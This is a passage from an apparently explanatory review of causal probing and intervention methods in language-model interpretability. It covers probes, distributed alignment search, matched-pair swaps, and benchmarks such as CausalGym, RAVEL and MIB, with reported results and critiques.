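Tucker and colleagues then used the probes to correct mistakes. When they encoded the right structure in the question-answering model's hidden states, the model did better on questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This is evidence that the model uses syntax. But two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, barely responded to any probe.

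Dropout makes a researcher less likely to miss a feature the model uses, but more likely to change one that is only correlated with the property. Suppose the two nouns in the toy models match in number in nine sentences out of ten. An ordinary probe for the subject's number could be right every time using *s* alone. When dropout removes *s*, the probe can still be right 90% of the time using *n*, so it will learn to use *n* as well. An intervention with that probe then changes both *s* and *n*.

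### Linear or nonlinear probes?

Choosing a probe means making an assumption about how the model encodes the property. A linear probe separates the values with a flat boundary, so the same direction leads across it from every state. A nonlinear probe's boundary can curve, so the best direction can vary from state to state. In a BERT-like model, for example, the direction that makes a noun plural might depend on the noun.

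Only a nonlinear probe can detect some properties, such as whether the two nouns match in the toy models. Switching this property is still ambiguous, because changing either noun turns a matching pair into a mismatched one. Changing *s* would alter model A's verb and changing *n* would not, so the result would depend on the direction of the gradient.

No single kind of probe worked best for every purpose in the experiments on BERT. Hao and Linzen switched most of its verbs between singular and plural using only linear directions, while Tucker, Qian and Levy found that multilayer distance probes changed its predictions more than a linear one did. Canby and colleagues found nonlinear interventions more reliable in the early and middle layers and linear ones more reliable near the end. A plausible reason is that BERT has little processing left after its final layers, so information about the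 answer must already be easy to read out.

A flexible probe can still have the wrong boundary. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) also tested AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on Llama 3 8B. They warn that a probe's boundary may not match how the model encodes and uses the property.

Davies and colleagues suggest running the same gradient-based intervention with linear and nonlinear probes and comparing the effects. If the effects are similar, a linear encoding may be enough to explain the model's behaviour. If the nonlinear probe has a larger effect, the linear probe may have missed part of the encoding, or the nonlinear intervention may have changed more of the other information in the hidden state.

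## What do matched pairs of inputs add?

A researcher who edits a hidden state with a probe has to choose how far to move it and trust that the probe's direction changes only the intended property. A second input can remove some of this guesswork. To make the subject of "The boy with the keys" (the base) plural, the researcher also runs the model on "The boys with the keys" (the source) and copies part of the hidden state from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention. Huang and Chang used this kind of swap to study a vision model that counts.

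Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL* that most possible changes to a hidden state would give it a value that no input produces. The model does produce a copied value for at least one input, although combining that value with the rest of the base input's state may still create a combination that no input produces.

Copying part of a hidden state can show more than copying all of it. Suppose the base is "The boy with the keys", which has the hidden state (−1, +1) in the toy models, and the source is "The boys with the key", which has (+1, −1). Copying the whole state from the source into the base would just reproduce the model's answer to the source, without showing which noun's number mattered. Copying only the first entry gives (+1, +1). Model A then switches from "locks" to "lock", so it uses the subject's number.

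### Distributed alignment search

This works only if an entry of the hidden state encodes the subject's number and nothing else. In real models, a property is usually spread over many entries, each of which also helps to encode other properties.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the state's two entries sum to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the state (−0.34, 0.94), which sums to 0.60, so the answer is "false". The inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

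Copying only the first input from the second run into the first run should make the network output "true", because both inputs would then be 1. But copying the first entry of the state gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". If we undo the rotation before copying, the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and the network outputs "true" after we restore the rotation. This shows that the network encodes the two inputs separately, along directions that don't line up with individual entries.

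Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm for the task, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb", in which the subject's number is an intermediate variable. They then choose a layer, a position and the number of dimensions, *k*, that the variable may occupy. (*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns *k*.) For each base and source, they work out what the algorithm would output if the variable had its value from the source and everything else came from the base.

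DAS then rotates both hidden states, copies *k* coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and lets the model finish its computation. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the algorithm's, so it is low when the model gives the algorithm's answer a high probability. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce this loss and leaves the model unchanged.

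We can write the swap as

h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The *k* columns of Q are the learned directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Qᵀ measures how far apart the two states are along each direction, and Q adds that difference to the base. Unlike AlterRep, DAS doesn't require choosing an intervention strength, because the source determines how far the state moves.

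Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. To test the algorithm "match the verb to the subject" on the toy models, we copy the first entry from one randomly chosen sentence (the source) to another (the base). Model A always produces the verb that matches the source's subject, so it scores 100%. In model B, the base's nearby noun outweighs the copied value, so the verb is right only if that noun has the same number as the source's subject. If singular and plural are equally common, model B scores 50%.

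Random pairing removes the correlation that let B get 90% of its verbs right, because the two numbers that matter here come from different sentences. B would therefore score 50% even if the two nouns matched in nine sentences out of ten.

### What does a successful swap show?

The theory behind these experiments is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. The copied part of the hidden state then plays the same role in the network as the variable does in the algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a network has a particular causal structure when it satisfies a number of claims about what would happen under interventions. Real networks rarely satisfy all of these claims, so researchers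 use interchange intervention accuracy to measure how close a network comes.

Success doesn't show that the algorithm is the only correct description. "Match the verb to the nearby noun" would score 100% on model B if we looked only at the chosen verb, even though B's margin also depends on the subject. The result also applies only to the inputs, layer and position tested. As *PLOT* (2026) notes, the alignment specifies how to intervene, but not which hidden states correspond to which values of the variable.

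Geiger and colleagues used DAS to study a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. They tested whether the network does this by checking if each pair matches and then comparing the results. In the network's first layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy for this algorithm, while the best group of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached only 60%. These figures are the best of three runs on the training data, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers then used DAS to look for an encoding of the first object itself within the directions for "the first pair matches", but it did no better than chance, so the network seems to have encoded the relation between the objects, not just the objects.

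In a second experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another, in pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". An algorithm for this task checks whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 100% accuracy, this time in layer 9. But unlike in the first experiment, it could also split the directions for "the first word implies the second" into separate encodings of the two words, with 97–98% accuracy. The directions apparently stored the two words together rather than the relation between them.

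A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the model has already computed the property at that layer. The copied part may contain only the information that later layers use to compute it.

### Grammatical pairs

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods on 29 English grammar tasks, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The second noun is the same in both, so the expected change in the verb depends only on the subject.

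Every method supplied one direction, and the intervention replaced only the component of the base's hidden state along that direction with the source's. The comparison is fair because the methods differ only in how they find the direction. DAS learns it by maximising the probability of the source's continuation, while a linear probe finds it by learning to classify the hidden states. The score is the average increase in the log odds of the source's continuation over the base's, taken at the best position in each layer and then averaged over layers. A score of zero means the swap had no effect.

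DAS might score highly partly because it can make the model produce almost any output. To check this, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They replaced the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give", trained DAS to make the model produce these instead, and subtracted the effect from the original score.

| Method | Pythia 70M: effect | Pythia 70M: effect minus control | Pythia 6.9B: effect | Pythia 6.9B: effect minus control |
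|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between averages | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect in both models, but its lead disappears after the subtraction. In every model with at least 160 million parameters, the linear probe does better on the adjusted score. The subtraction is a crude correction, since DAS learns a new direction for the control task, and finding one that produces "dog" doesn't prove that the direction for agreement is artificial. But because DAS can find such a direction, we shouldn't use the size of its effect to measure how much the model uses a property. DAS can also produce the expected output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

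Repeating the swap at every position and layer shows where the information is. The word "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", but "some" is the natural choice if the sentence begins with "The athlete". In Pythia-1b, the swaps that affected this choice were at "that" in early layers, "has" in the middle layers and "landed" in later ones. Earlier in training, the information seemed to go directly from the first word to the end of the sentence, and the intermediate steps developed later.

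### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

CausalGym measures whether a swap changes the output, but not whether it also changes other properties. RAVEL tests both. Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the feature for the continent should make the model answer "Asia". But if the base is "People in Paris speak", copying the same feature should leave the answer as "French".

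Huang and colleagues built such tests for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and ran them on Llama2-7B. They call the share of successful changes Cause and the share of other attributes that stay the same Iso. The overall score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

They also extended DAS to train for both aims at once. This multi-task version did best, scoring 60.1% on entities not seen in training and 65.6% on new prompts. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%, and copying the whole hidden state scored about 40%.

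An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. The tests use only facts the model knows, so its Cause would be about 0 and its Iso about 1. Ordinary DAS is therefore only slightly better than leaving the model alone. Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to split hidden states into many directions, scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts.

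Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods. For example, changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude. The methods may have failed to find the right directions, or the model may encode these attributes together. Alternatively, the model may work out a city's language from its country, in which case a perfect change to the country should also change the language. RAVEL would count that as a side effect, although it would be part of how the model normally works.

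The Iso score for a city's country rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, so the attributes seem to become easier to separate as the model processes the input.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended this kind of comparison to algorithms with several steps. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. The second track uses arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, RAVEL's questions about cities, and sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model does every task.

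In two-digit addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. The base might be 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the model uses this variable, copying its value from the source to the base should change the base's answer from 42 to 32.

The multiple-choice task separates the position of the right answer from its letter, two variables that usually go together. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source uses other letters and its second option, labelled R, is correct. Copying the position from the source to the base should make the model answer "B", the letter of the base's second option, while copying the letter should make it answer "R".

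DAS did best overall. As Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, this is unsurprising because it was the only method that built its features using the algorithm's predictions. The other methods started from existing features, such as single neurons or the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and learned which ones to copy. Autoencoder directions generally did no better than neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from a November 2025 competition. Lea Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two extensions of DAS. Both use nonlinear functions during training, and one also adds a small neural network. The table gives accuracy (%) in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

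| Method | Answer's position | Carrying a one | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 65 | 83 | 64 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 58 | 80 | 59 |
| Selected autoencoder directions | 65 | 55 | 72 | 57 |
| Whole hidden state | 68 | 45 | 62 | 53 |
| DAS with a nonlinear function | not submitted | 65 | 89 | 79 |
| DAS with a small neural network | 94 | not submitted | 89 | 78 |

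The new methods did no better than DAS on carrying, but much better at isolating a city's country, where doing nothing would again score about 50%. Arad and colleagues warn that highly flexible methods may be able to find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. Here the simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out.

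The result for carrying is hard to interpret. Llama may not use a carry variable, or it may encode one in a form that these methods can't isolate.

### Changing the text instead

A researcher can also compare the model's behaviour on the two inputs without copying anything between them. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this with Spanish sentences from ordinary text. Their program makes the noun in "El programador talentoso escribió el código" feminine and changes the words that have to agree with it, which gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". Both sentences mean "The talented programmer wrote the code". A native speaker judged 73 of 100 rewritten sentences correct.

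The pairs exposed a weakness in ordinary probes. Probes that predicted grammatical gender from a representation of the whole sentence were over 90% accurate on the original text, but only about 60% accurate when the data also included the rewritten sentences. They had probably relied on other words that tend to occur with masculine or feminine nouns.

Amini and colleagues also measured how gender changes a noun's hidden state in BERT. They averaged the difference within matched pairs and compared this average with the simpler difference between all masculine and all feminine nouns. The paired estimate had nearly the same direction in two collections of text, while the simpler estimate was less consistent. Estimates from fixed-template sentences had a rather different direction, which suggests that results from templates may not carry over to ordinary text.

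This approach can also detect effects on the output. In a version of RoBERTa, making a noun feminine raised the probability of "hermosa" ("beautiful"), while making it masculine raised that of "racional" ("rational"). But the rewriting changes the article and the noun's ending as well as its gender, and any of these could affect the model.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that all such experiments have this problem, because changing a property in a prompt also changes the words. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone does not show gender bias.

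Yang and colleagues propose comparing each targeted change with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text, because paraphrasing more of the text can change more answers. On one medical question, Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer for 6% of prompts when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and for 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, and none of those were for gender. All 5 were for adding expressive language in the smaller of two models.

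This doesn't show that gender has no effect. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. The two kinds of edit could also change answers at similar rates even if only one consistently favoured a particular answer.

Yang and colleagues found such an effect when they asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. So a baseline doesn't necessarily hide a small but consistent effect.

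The same objection applies to swaps between hidden states. "Boy" and "boys" are different words, so a swap could transfer more than number. A natural control would copy the hidden state from "The girl with the keys" into "The boy with the keys". Both subjects are singular, so the verb should stay the same.

### Properties without a clean pair

Matched pairs are most useful when it is clear what should change and what should stay the same, but for many properties no such pair exists. The Spanish word "puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so changing the gender would require a different noun. Amini and colleagues therefore studied gender only in nouns for people and animals. Even then, some rewritten sentences were grammatical but strange, such as one about a man who gives birth to six babies, and a model might respond to the strangeness instead of the gender.

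The problem is worse for a model's awareness of being tested, which researchers can't easily change through the prompt. A probe for this awareness can also go wrong if test prompts and real prompts differ in topic, style or length, but researchers can train it on varied prompts without pairing each one.

DAS also requires more knowledge of the task than a probe does, because the researcher must know what the model should output after each swap. This is easy for verbs and sums but much harder for open-ended answers. Mueller and colleagues exclude inputs that the model gets wrong, so their benchmark provides little evidence about the features that cause mistakes.

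Matched pairs can also improve probing. The linear probes that performed so well in CausalGym were trained on sentences in which only the relevant property affected the continuation, so matched pairs may provide much of their benefit even without DAS.

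## How well do the interventions do what they are meant to do?

RAVEL detects side effects through the model's answers, whereas Canby and colleagues check the altered hidden state directly with a second set of probes, which they call validation probes. One checks whether the subject's grammatical number has changed, and the other whether the nearby noun's number has stayed the same. This method needs labels for both properties but no matched pairs of sentences.

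### Checking an intervention with a second set of probes

Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on different sentences from the probes that guide the interventions. Evaluating an intervention with the same probe that guided it would mean little, because a gradient-based intervention changes the hidden state until that probe gives the desired answer. The sentences come from a set of over a million Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues published in 2016. Canby and colleagues use 40% for the validation probes, 40% for the probes that guide the interventions, and 20% for testing.

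The validation probes also have to distinguish the two properties. In the test sentences with a nearby noun, that noun is plural after about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. A probe for one noun's number could therefore become slightly more accurate by using the other's. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues drop sentences from the validation probes' training data until the two nouns' numbers are independent. They leave the correlation in the data for the intervention probes because researchers often can't remove it in practice.

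Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities are to those a perfect intervention would produce. For a switch to a new value, the formula is

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

Here δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. After a perfect switch to plural, the probability of "plural" would be 1, so completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural".

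After a perfect removal, the probe should give equal probabilities to all *k* values of the property. No distribution is further than 1 − 1/*k* from this goal, so the formula rescales the distance:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P_after, P_uniform)

Selectivity compares the probabilities for the other property before and after the intervention:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where *m* is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

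reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. In BERT's final layer, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.0000 and a selectivity of 0.7162, so its reliability was 2 × 0.7162 / 1.7162 = 0.8346. Reliability is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness near zero, so its reliability is also near zero. RAVEL's simple average would give the same intervention about 50%.

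The toy models show what these scores can detect. Suppose each validation probe reads one entry *x* of the hidden state (*s*, *n*) and gives "plural" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). This is 98% when *x* is +1 and 2% when *x* is −1. Suppose a researcher then tries to make the subject plural with an FGSM step that raises both entries by 1.5.

On "The boy with the key", the intervention moves the state from (−1, −1) to (0.5, 0.5). Completeness is 0.88, but selectivity is only 0.12 because the intervention also makes the nearby noun look plural. This side effect lowers reliability to 0.21.

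On "The boy with the keys", the state goes from (−1, 1) to (0.5, 2.5). The change to *n* is just as large, but selectivity is 0.98 and reliability 0.93. The validation probe already gave a probability close to 1 that the noun was plural, so moving *n* further in that direction hardly affects its output. The change to *n* still raises model B's margin, so high selectivity doesn't guarantee that an intervention leaves the model's use of other properties unchanged.

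### Results for five models

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models, intervening on the subject's grammatical number at the position of the missing verb. They tried each method at many strengths, and the table gives the highest reliability each method reached in the final layer. AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks. A dash marks a method the researchers skipped on the two largest models to save computation.

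| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (linear switch) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (gradient-based switch) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (gradient-based switch) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
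| AutoAttack (gradient-based switch) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

The gradient-based methods, which used nonlinear probes, were the most reliable in every layer of four of the five models. In the fifth, BERT, they were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12.

How these methods rank on BERT is a poor predictor of how they rank on other models. This matters because much of the earlier research used BERT and, as Canby and colleagues note, researchers designed many of the methods with it in mind. AlterRep's reliability fell from 0.835 on BERT to 0.519 on the largest Pythia model.

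Stronger interventions were generally more complete and less selective. No method reached perfect completeness in Pythia-160M's final layer without losing some selectivity, but the gradient-based methods lost very little. INLP and RLACE tended to be much more selective than complete. Canby and colleagues think this is because the designers of these two methods tried to minimise damage to other information.

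The choice of strength therefore matters a lot, and researchers can use validation probes to make it. However, the scores in the table are best cases, because they show each method at its highest-scoring strength. A researcher without labels for the nearby noun's number couldn't choose the strength this way.

Canby and colleagues also checked whether more reliable interventions had larger effects on the model's choice of verb. BERT chose the right verb in 98.62% of the test sentences before any intervention. For most methods and strengths, more reliable interventions lowered this accuracy more, and the switching methods reduced it to nearly zero at their most effective.

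The relationship does not hold at high strengths. When Canby and colleagues strengthened the gradient-based methods past the point of maximum reliability, accuracy kept falling while selectivity got worse. The size of the effect thus follows completeness more closely than reliability, so a researcher who chose the intervention with the largest effect would choose a needlessly destructive one.

### Why does removal score so badly on BERT?

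In a 2024 draft, Canby and colleagues suggested that erasing grammatical number may be the wrong kind of operation, because no ordinary sentence has a subject with "null" number.

The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 omits this argument, and its results for other models don't fit the argument well. Pythia's training text contained no null number either, but INLP scored 0.841 on Pythia-1.4B and beat AlterRep on all three Pythia models. AlterRep uses the same directions as INLP, so for these models, moving the state onto the boundary worked better than moving it across.

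The low scores on BERT may instead reflect how the validation probes behave on unfamiliar states. The probes' training data contains no erased states, so training does not lead them to assign equal probabilities to singular and plural on such states. About 70% of the subjects are singular, and Canby and colleagues keep this proportion in the training data. If an intervention erased number perfectly but the probe defaulted to 70% singular and 30% plural, the distance from 50–50 would be 0.2, and completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Even with perfect selectivity, reliability would be only 0.75.

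Canby and colleagues defend the 50–50 goal by arguing that a validation probe should decode what the model represents, not predict the true answer. If the model no longer represents either number, the probe should favour neither. They add that there is no reason to expect a frozen probe to reproduce the 70–30 split on states outside its training data. That is true, but there is no reason to expect a 50–50 split either.

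INLP and RLACE may also have left nonlinear traces of number behind. The validation probes in the main results were small neural networks, which could have detected such traces. But Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes and got very similar scores, so nonlinear traces are probably not the main explanation.

Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found to be more targeted than INLP. The low scores are therefore evidence against only the two removal methods tested, and only on BERT.

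### Problems with judging probes by probes

An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained on similar data. Similarly, a gradient-based intervention that misleads one probe may mislead a validation probe without changing the feature that the model uses. Measuring the change in the model's verbs partly guards against this, because the model's own output layer is not a probe. But Canby and colleagues measured that change only in the final layer, so they did not check the high scores in earlier layers this way.

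In the final layer, BERT's choice of verb matches the subject's number in 98.62% of sentences, so a probe trained to predict the subject's number could instead be detecting which verb BERT is about to choose. Making *s* and *n* independent in the training data doesn't help, because the subject's number and BERT's choice still match almost perfectly. Completeness in this layer may therefore measure how far the intervention changed the chosen verb, which would explain why more complete interventions had larger effects on the verb.

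The sentences that BERT gets wrong could show whether the validation probe detects more than BERT's decision, because in them the chosen verb doesn't match the subject's number. BERT's error rate is 1.38% on a test set of about 305,000 sentences, which gives roughly 4,200 errors. The probe does detect more than the decision if its output usually matches the subject's true number on these sentences.

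The scores also depend heavily on which other property the researcher checks. For example, a crude intervention could replace the entire hidden state with a fixed one, saved from "The boys with the key" to make a subject plural or from "The boy with the key" to make it singular. If the validation probes are nearly certain of their answers, completeness is close to 1. The nearby noun, "key", is singular in both saved states. In the test sentences that have a nearby noun, it is already singular 81.5% of the time, so the intervention leaves its number unchanged in those cases and changes it in the rest. Averaged over all the test sentences with a nearby noun, selectivity is about 0.82 and reliability about 0.90.

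The crude intervention scores higher than AlterRep on BERT, although it destroys everything else the hidden state encoded about the sentence. The gradient-based methods still do better on the other four models, where they score between 0.92 and 0.98. A test set with equal numbers of singular and plural nearby nouns would make the benchmark harder to do well on, because the crude intervention would score only about 0.67.

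Checking more properties would also help. Canby and colleagues chose one task with two binary properties to keep the first test of their framework simple, and they call for extending it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that broader tests would find more side effects. It evaluated several concepts together, including sentiment, tense and grammatical voice, and found that steering a single feature often affected many of them, even in idealised settings. Most features seemed sensitive to only one concept, so changing a feature that responds to only one property may still affect others.

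Even if the properties are the right ones, an accurate probe may measure a mixture of them, as the toy probe with the direction (0.8, 0.6) does.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how common such mixtures are in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one test, Klein trained probes to score how positive a restaurant review was about the service, using data in which the opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Klein then used the probes to score versions of reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. An ideal service score would stay the same.

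Some of the Qwen probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Changing the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. In another test, probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. Changing the person's gender moved the scores of 65 equally accurate probes by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. Their accuracy didn't show which one was least affected by gender.

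When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation, the average effect mostly disappeared. This supports Canby and colleagues' decision to make the two numbers independent for their validation probes. But in the restaurant reviews, many individual scores still moved. For Qwen, the typical probe's scores moved by about 25% of the gap on average, but increases and decreases largely cancelled out, leaving a net effect of 7%. Replacing neutral words with synonyms moved the scores by about 6%, although those edits were smaller. So a validation probe that is unbiased on average can still mismeasure what an intervention did to a particular state.

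Klein also found an easy way to choose a better probe, by picking the one that does best on examples where the two properties disagree. For the biographies, this reduced Qwen's average sensitivity to gender from 22% of the gap to 13%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For subject-verb agreement, it would mean choosing probes by their accuracy on sentences like "The boy with the keys". Researchers could also choose intervention probes this way, even when they can't remove the correlation from the training data.

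### Following the model's output instead of a probe

Khorasani and colleagues avoid the intervention probe altogether. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), uses the margin between the model's scores for two words. To make the model treat the subject of "The boy with the keys" as plural, they take the score for "lock" minus the score for "locks" and repeatedly move the hidden state in the direction that increases this difference:

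h_{t+1} = h_t + α ∇(score("lock") − score("locks"))

Khorasani and colleagues use 30 steps with a step size of α = 1. The gradient is easy to compute in the final layer, where the model scores each word by multiplying the hidden state by a vector for that word and adding a constant. The gradient of the margin is the vector for "lock" minus the vector for "locks". Moving the hidden state in this direction increases the margin at least as much as any other change of the same length.

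Subtracting the score for "locks" matters because the two words may have similar vectors, so a change that raises one score can also raise the other. When Khorasani and colleagues increased only the score of the new verb, completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

They evaluated HDMI with Canby and colleagues' validation probes on the same collection of Wikipedia sentences. These are the results for the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

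| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.9412 | 0.8117 | 0.8716 |
| AlterRep | 0.9490 | 0.6536 | 0.7741 |
| PGD | 0.5402 | 0.4149 | 0.4694 |
| FGSM | 0.5813 | 0.3337 | 0.4240 |

HDMI beat AlterRep because it was more selective. FGSM and PGD did far worse in Khorasani and colleagues' study than in Canby and colleagues'. FGSM, for example, scored only 0.61 on Pythia-70M in Khorasani and colleagues' study, compared with 0.93 on Pythia-160M in the other. The difference between the models may not be the only reason. Canby and colleagues tried 29 values of ε between 0.005 and 5, while Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10, so poor tuning may have exaggerated HDMI's advantage over the older gradient-based methods.

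Khorasani and colleagues also tested HDMI on 12 sets of sentences from CausalGym. On Llama, another method was more reliable in five of them:

- On one set with subordinate clauses, FGSM scored 0.968 and HDMI 0.946.
- On clefts, sentences such as "What the boy did was lock the door", FGSM scored 1.000 and HDMI 0.990.
- On all three sets of filler-gap sentences, in which a word like "who" belongs with a gap later in the sentence, at least one method beat HDMI. In the worst case HDMI scored 0.635, compared with 0.684 for AlterRep, 0.950 for PGD and 0.958 for FGSM.

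Some of HDMI's perfect scores on CausalGym are also less impressive than they look. In four of the sets, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both Llama and Pythia-70M, so reliability there measures only completeness. The other property in these tests was which preposition, if any, had appeared most recently near the verb. Selectivity was probably perfect because this property hardly varied within those four sets, so a validation probe could give the same answer whatever happened to the hidden state.

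### What does flipping the answer prove?

HDMI has a larger problem as a way to find out what a model uses. It chooses its edit to change the verb, so a changed verb is not evidence that the model was using the subject's number. For example, a model might ignore the subject and always produce "locks". In the final layer, HDMI would add the same multiple of the "lock" vector minus the "locks" vector as for any other model with those word vectors. Enough steps would always make this model produce "lock", even though it never used number.

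An intervention guided by a probe avoids this circularity because the probe learns from labels for the property, not from the model's answers. Moving the hidden state towards "plural subject" doesn't guarantee that the verb will change, because a selective intervention would leave the verb alone if the model ignored number.

Khorasani and colleagues judge HDMI only by what the validation probes detect in the altered state, not by the changed verb. This test is more informative because the direction of the edit can reveal what the answer depends on. In model A the margin is 2*s*, so HDMI changes only *s*, whereas in model B the margin is *s* + 1.5*n*, so HDMI changes *n* 1.5 times as much as *s*.

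Suppose HDMI moves model B's state for "The boy with the key" from (−1, −1) to (−0.2, 0.2). The margin is now +0.1, and B switches from "locks" to "lock". The edit has changed the sign of *n* but left *s* negative, so someone who looked only at the verb might wrongly conclude that B had begun to treat the subject as plural. With the validation probes from the FGSM example, completeness would be 0.31 and selectivity 0.32. The researcher could tell from these scores that the edit had not done what was intended, but would be relying on probes again, which HDMI was supposed to make unnecessary.

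This use of HDMI also requires intervening before the final layer. In the final layer, the direction depends only on the vectors for the two verbs, so it contains no information about how the model chose between them. A high completeness score in that layer may again mean only that the validation probe detects the verb the model is about to produce.

In one example from Khorasani and colleagues, an edit seemed to affect more than the word it targeted. They used the text-editing version of HDMI to change "his" to "her" in "the boy with the red shirt took his own bag". The model began its next sentence with "She", which they interpret as a sign that the hidden state now encoded the other gender. But the model could have inferred the gender from the text, which by then contained "her own bag".

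A better test would keep the text the same and measure something that HDMI did not optimise. For example, a researcher could compute the edit at the subject's position in an early layer, using only the margin between "lock" and "locks". They could then apply the same edit to "The boy with the keys hurt" and check whether the model now gives "themselves" a higher probability than "himself". The procedure would not have optimised for either pronoun, so this switch would be real evidence that the edit had changed the subject's number.

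## Can an intervention give the expected answer for the wrong reason?

HDMI can make a model change its verb even if the model never used the subject's number. Distributed alignment search (DAS) carries a similar risk because it also chooses directions by their effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a swap along a learned direction can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

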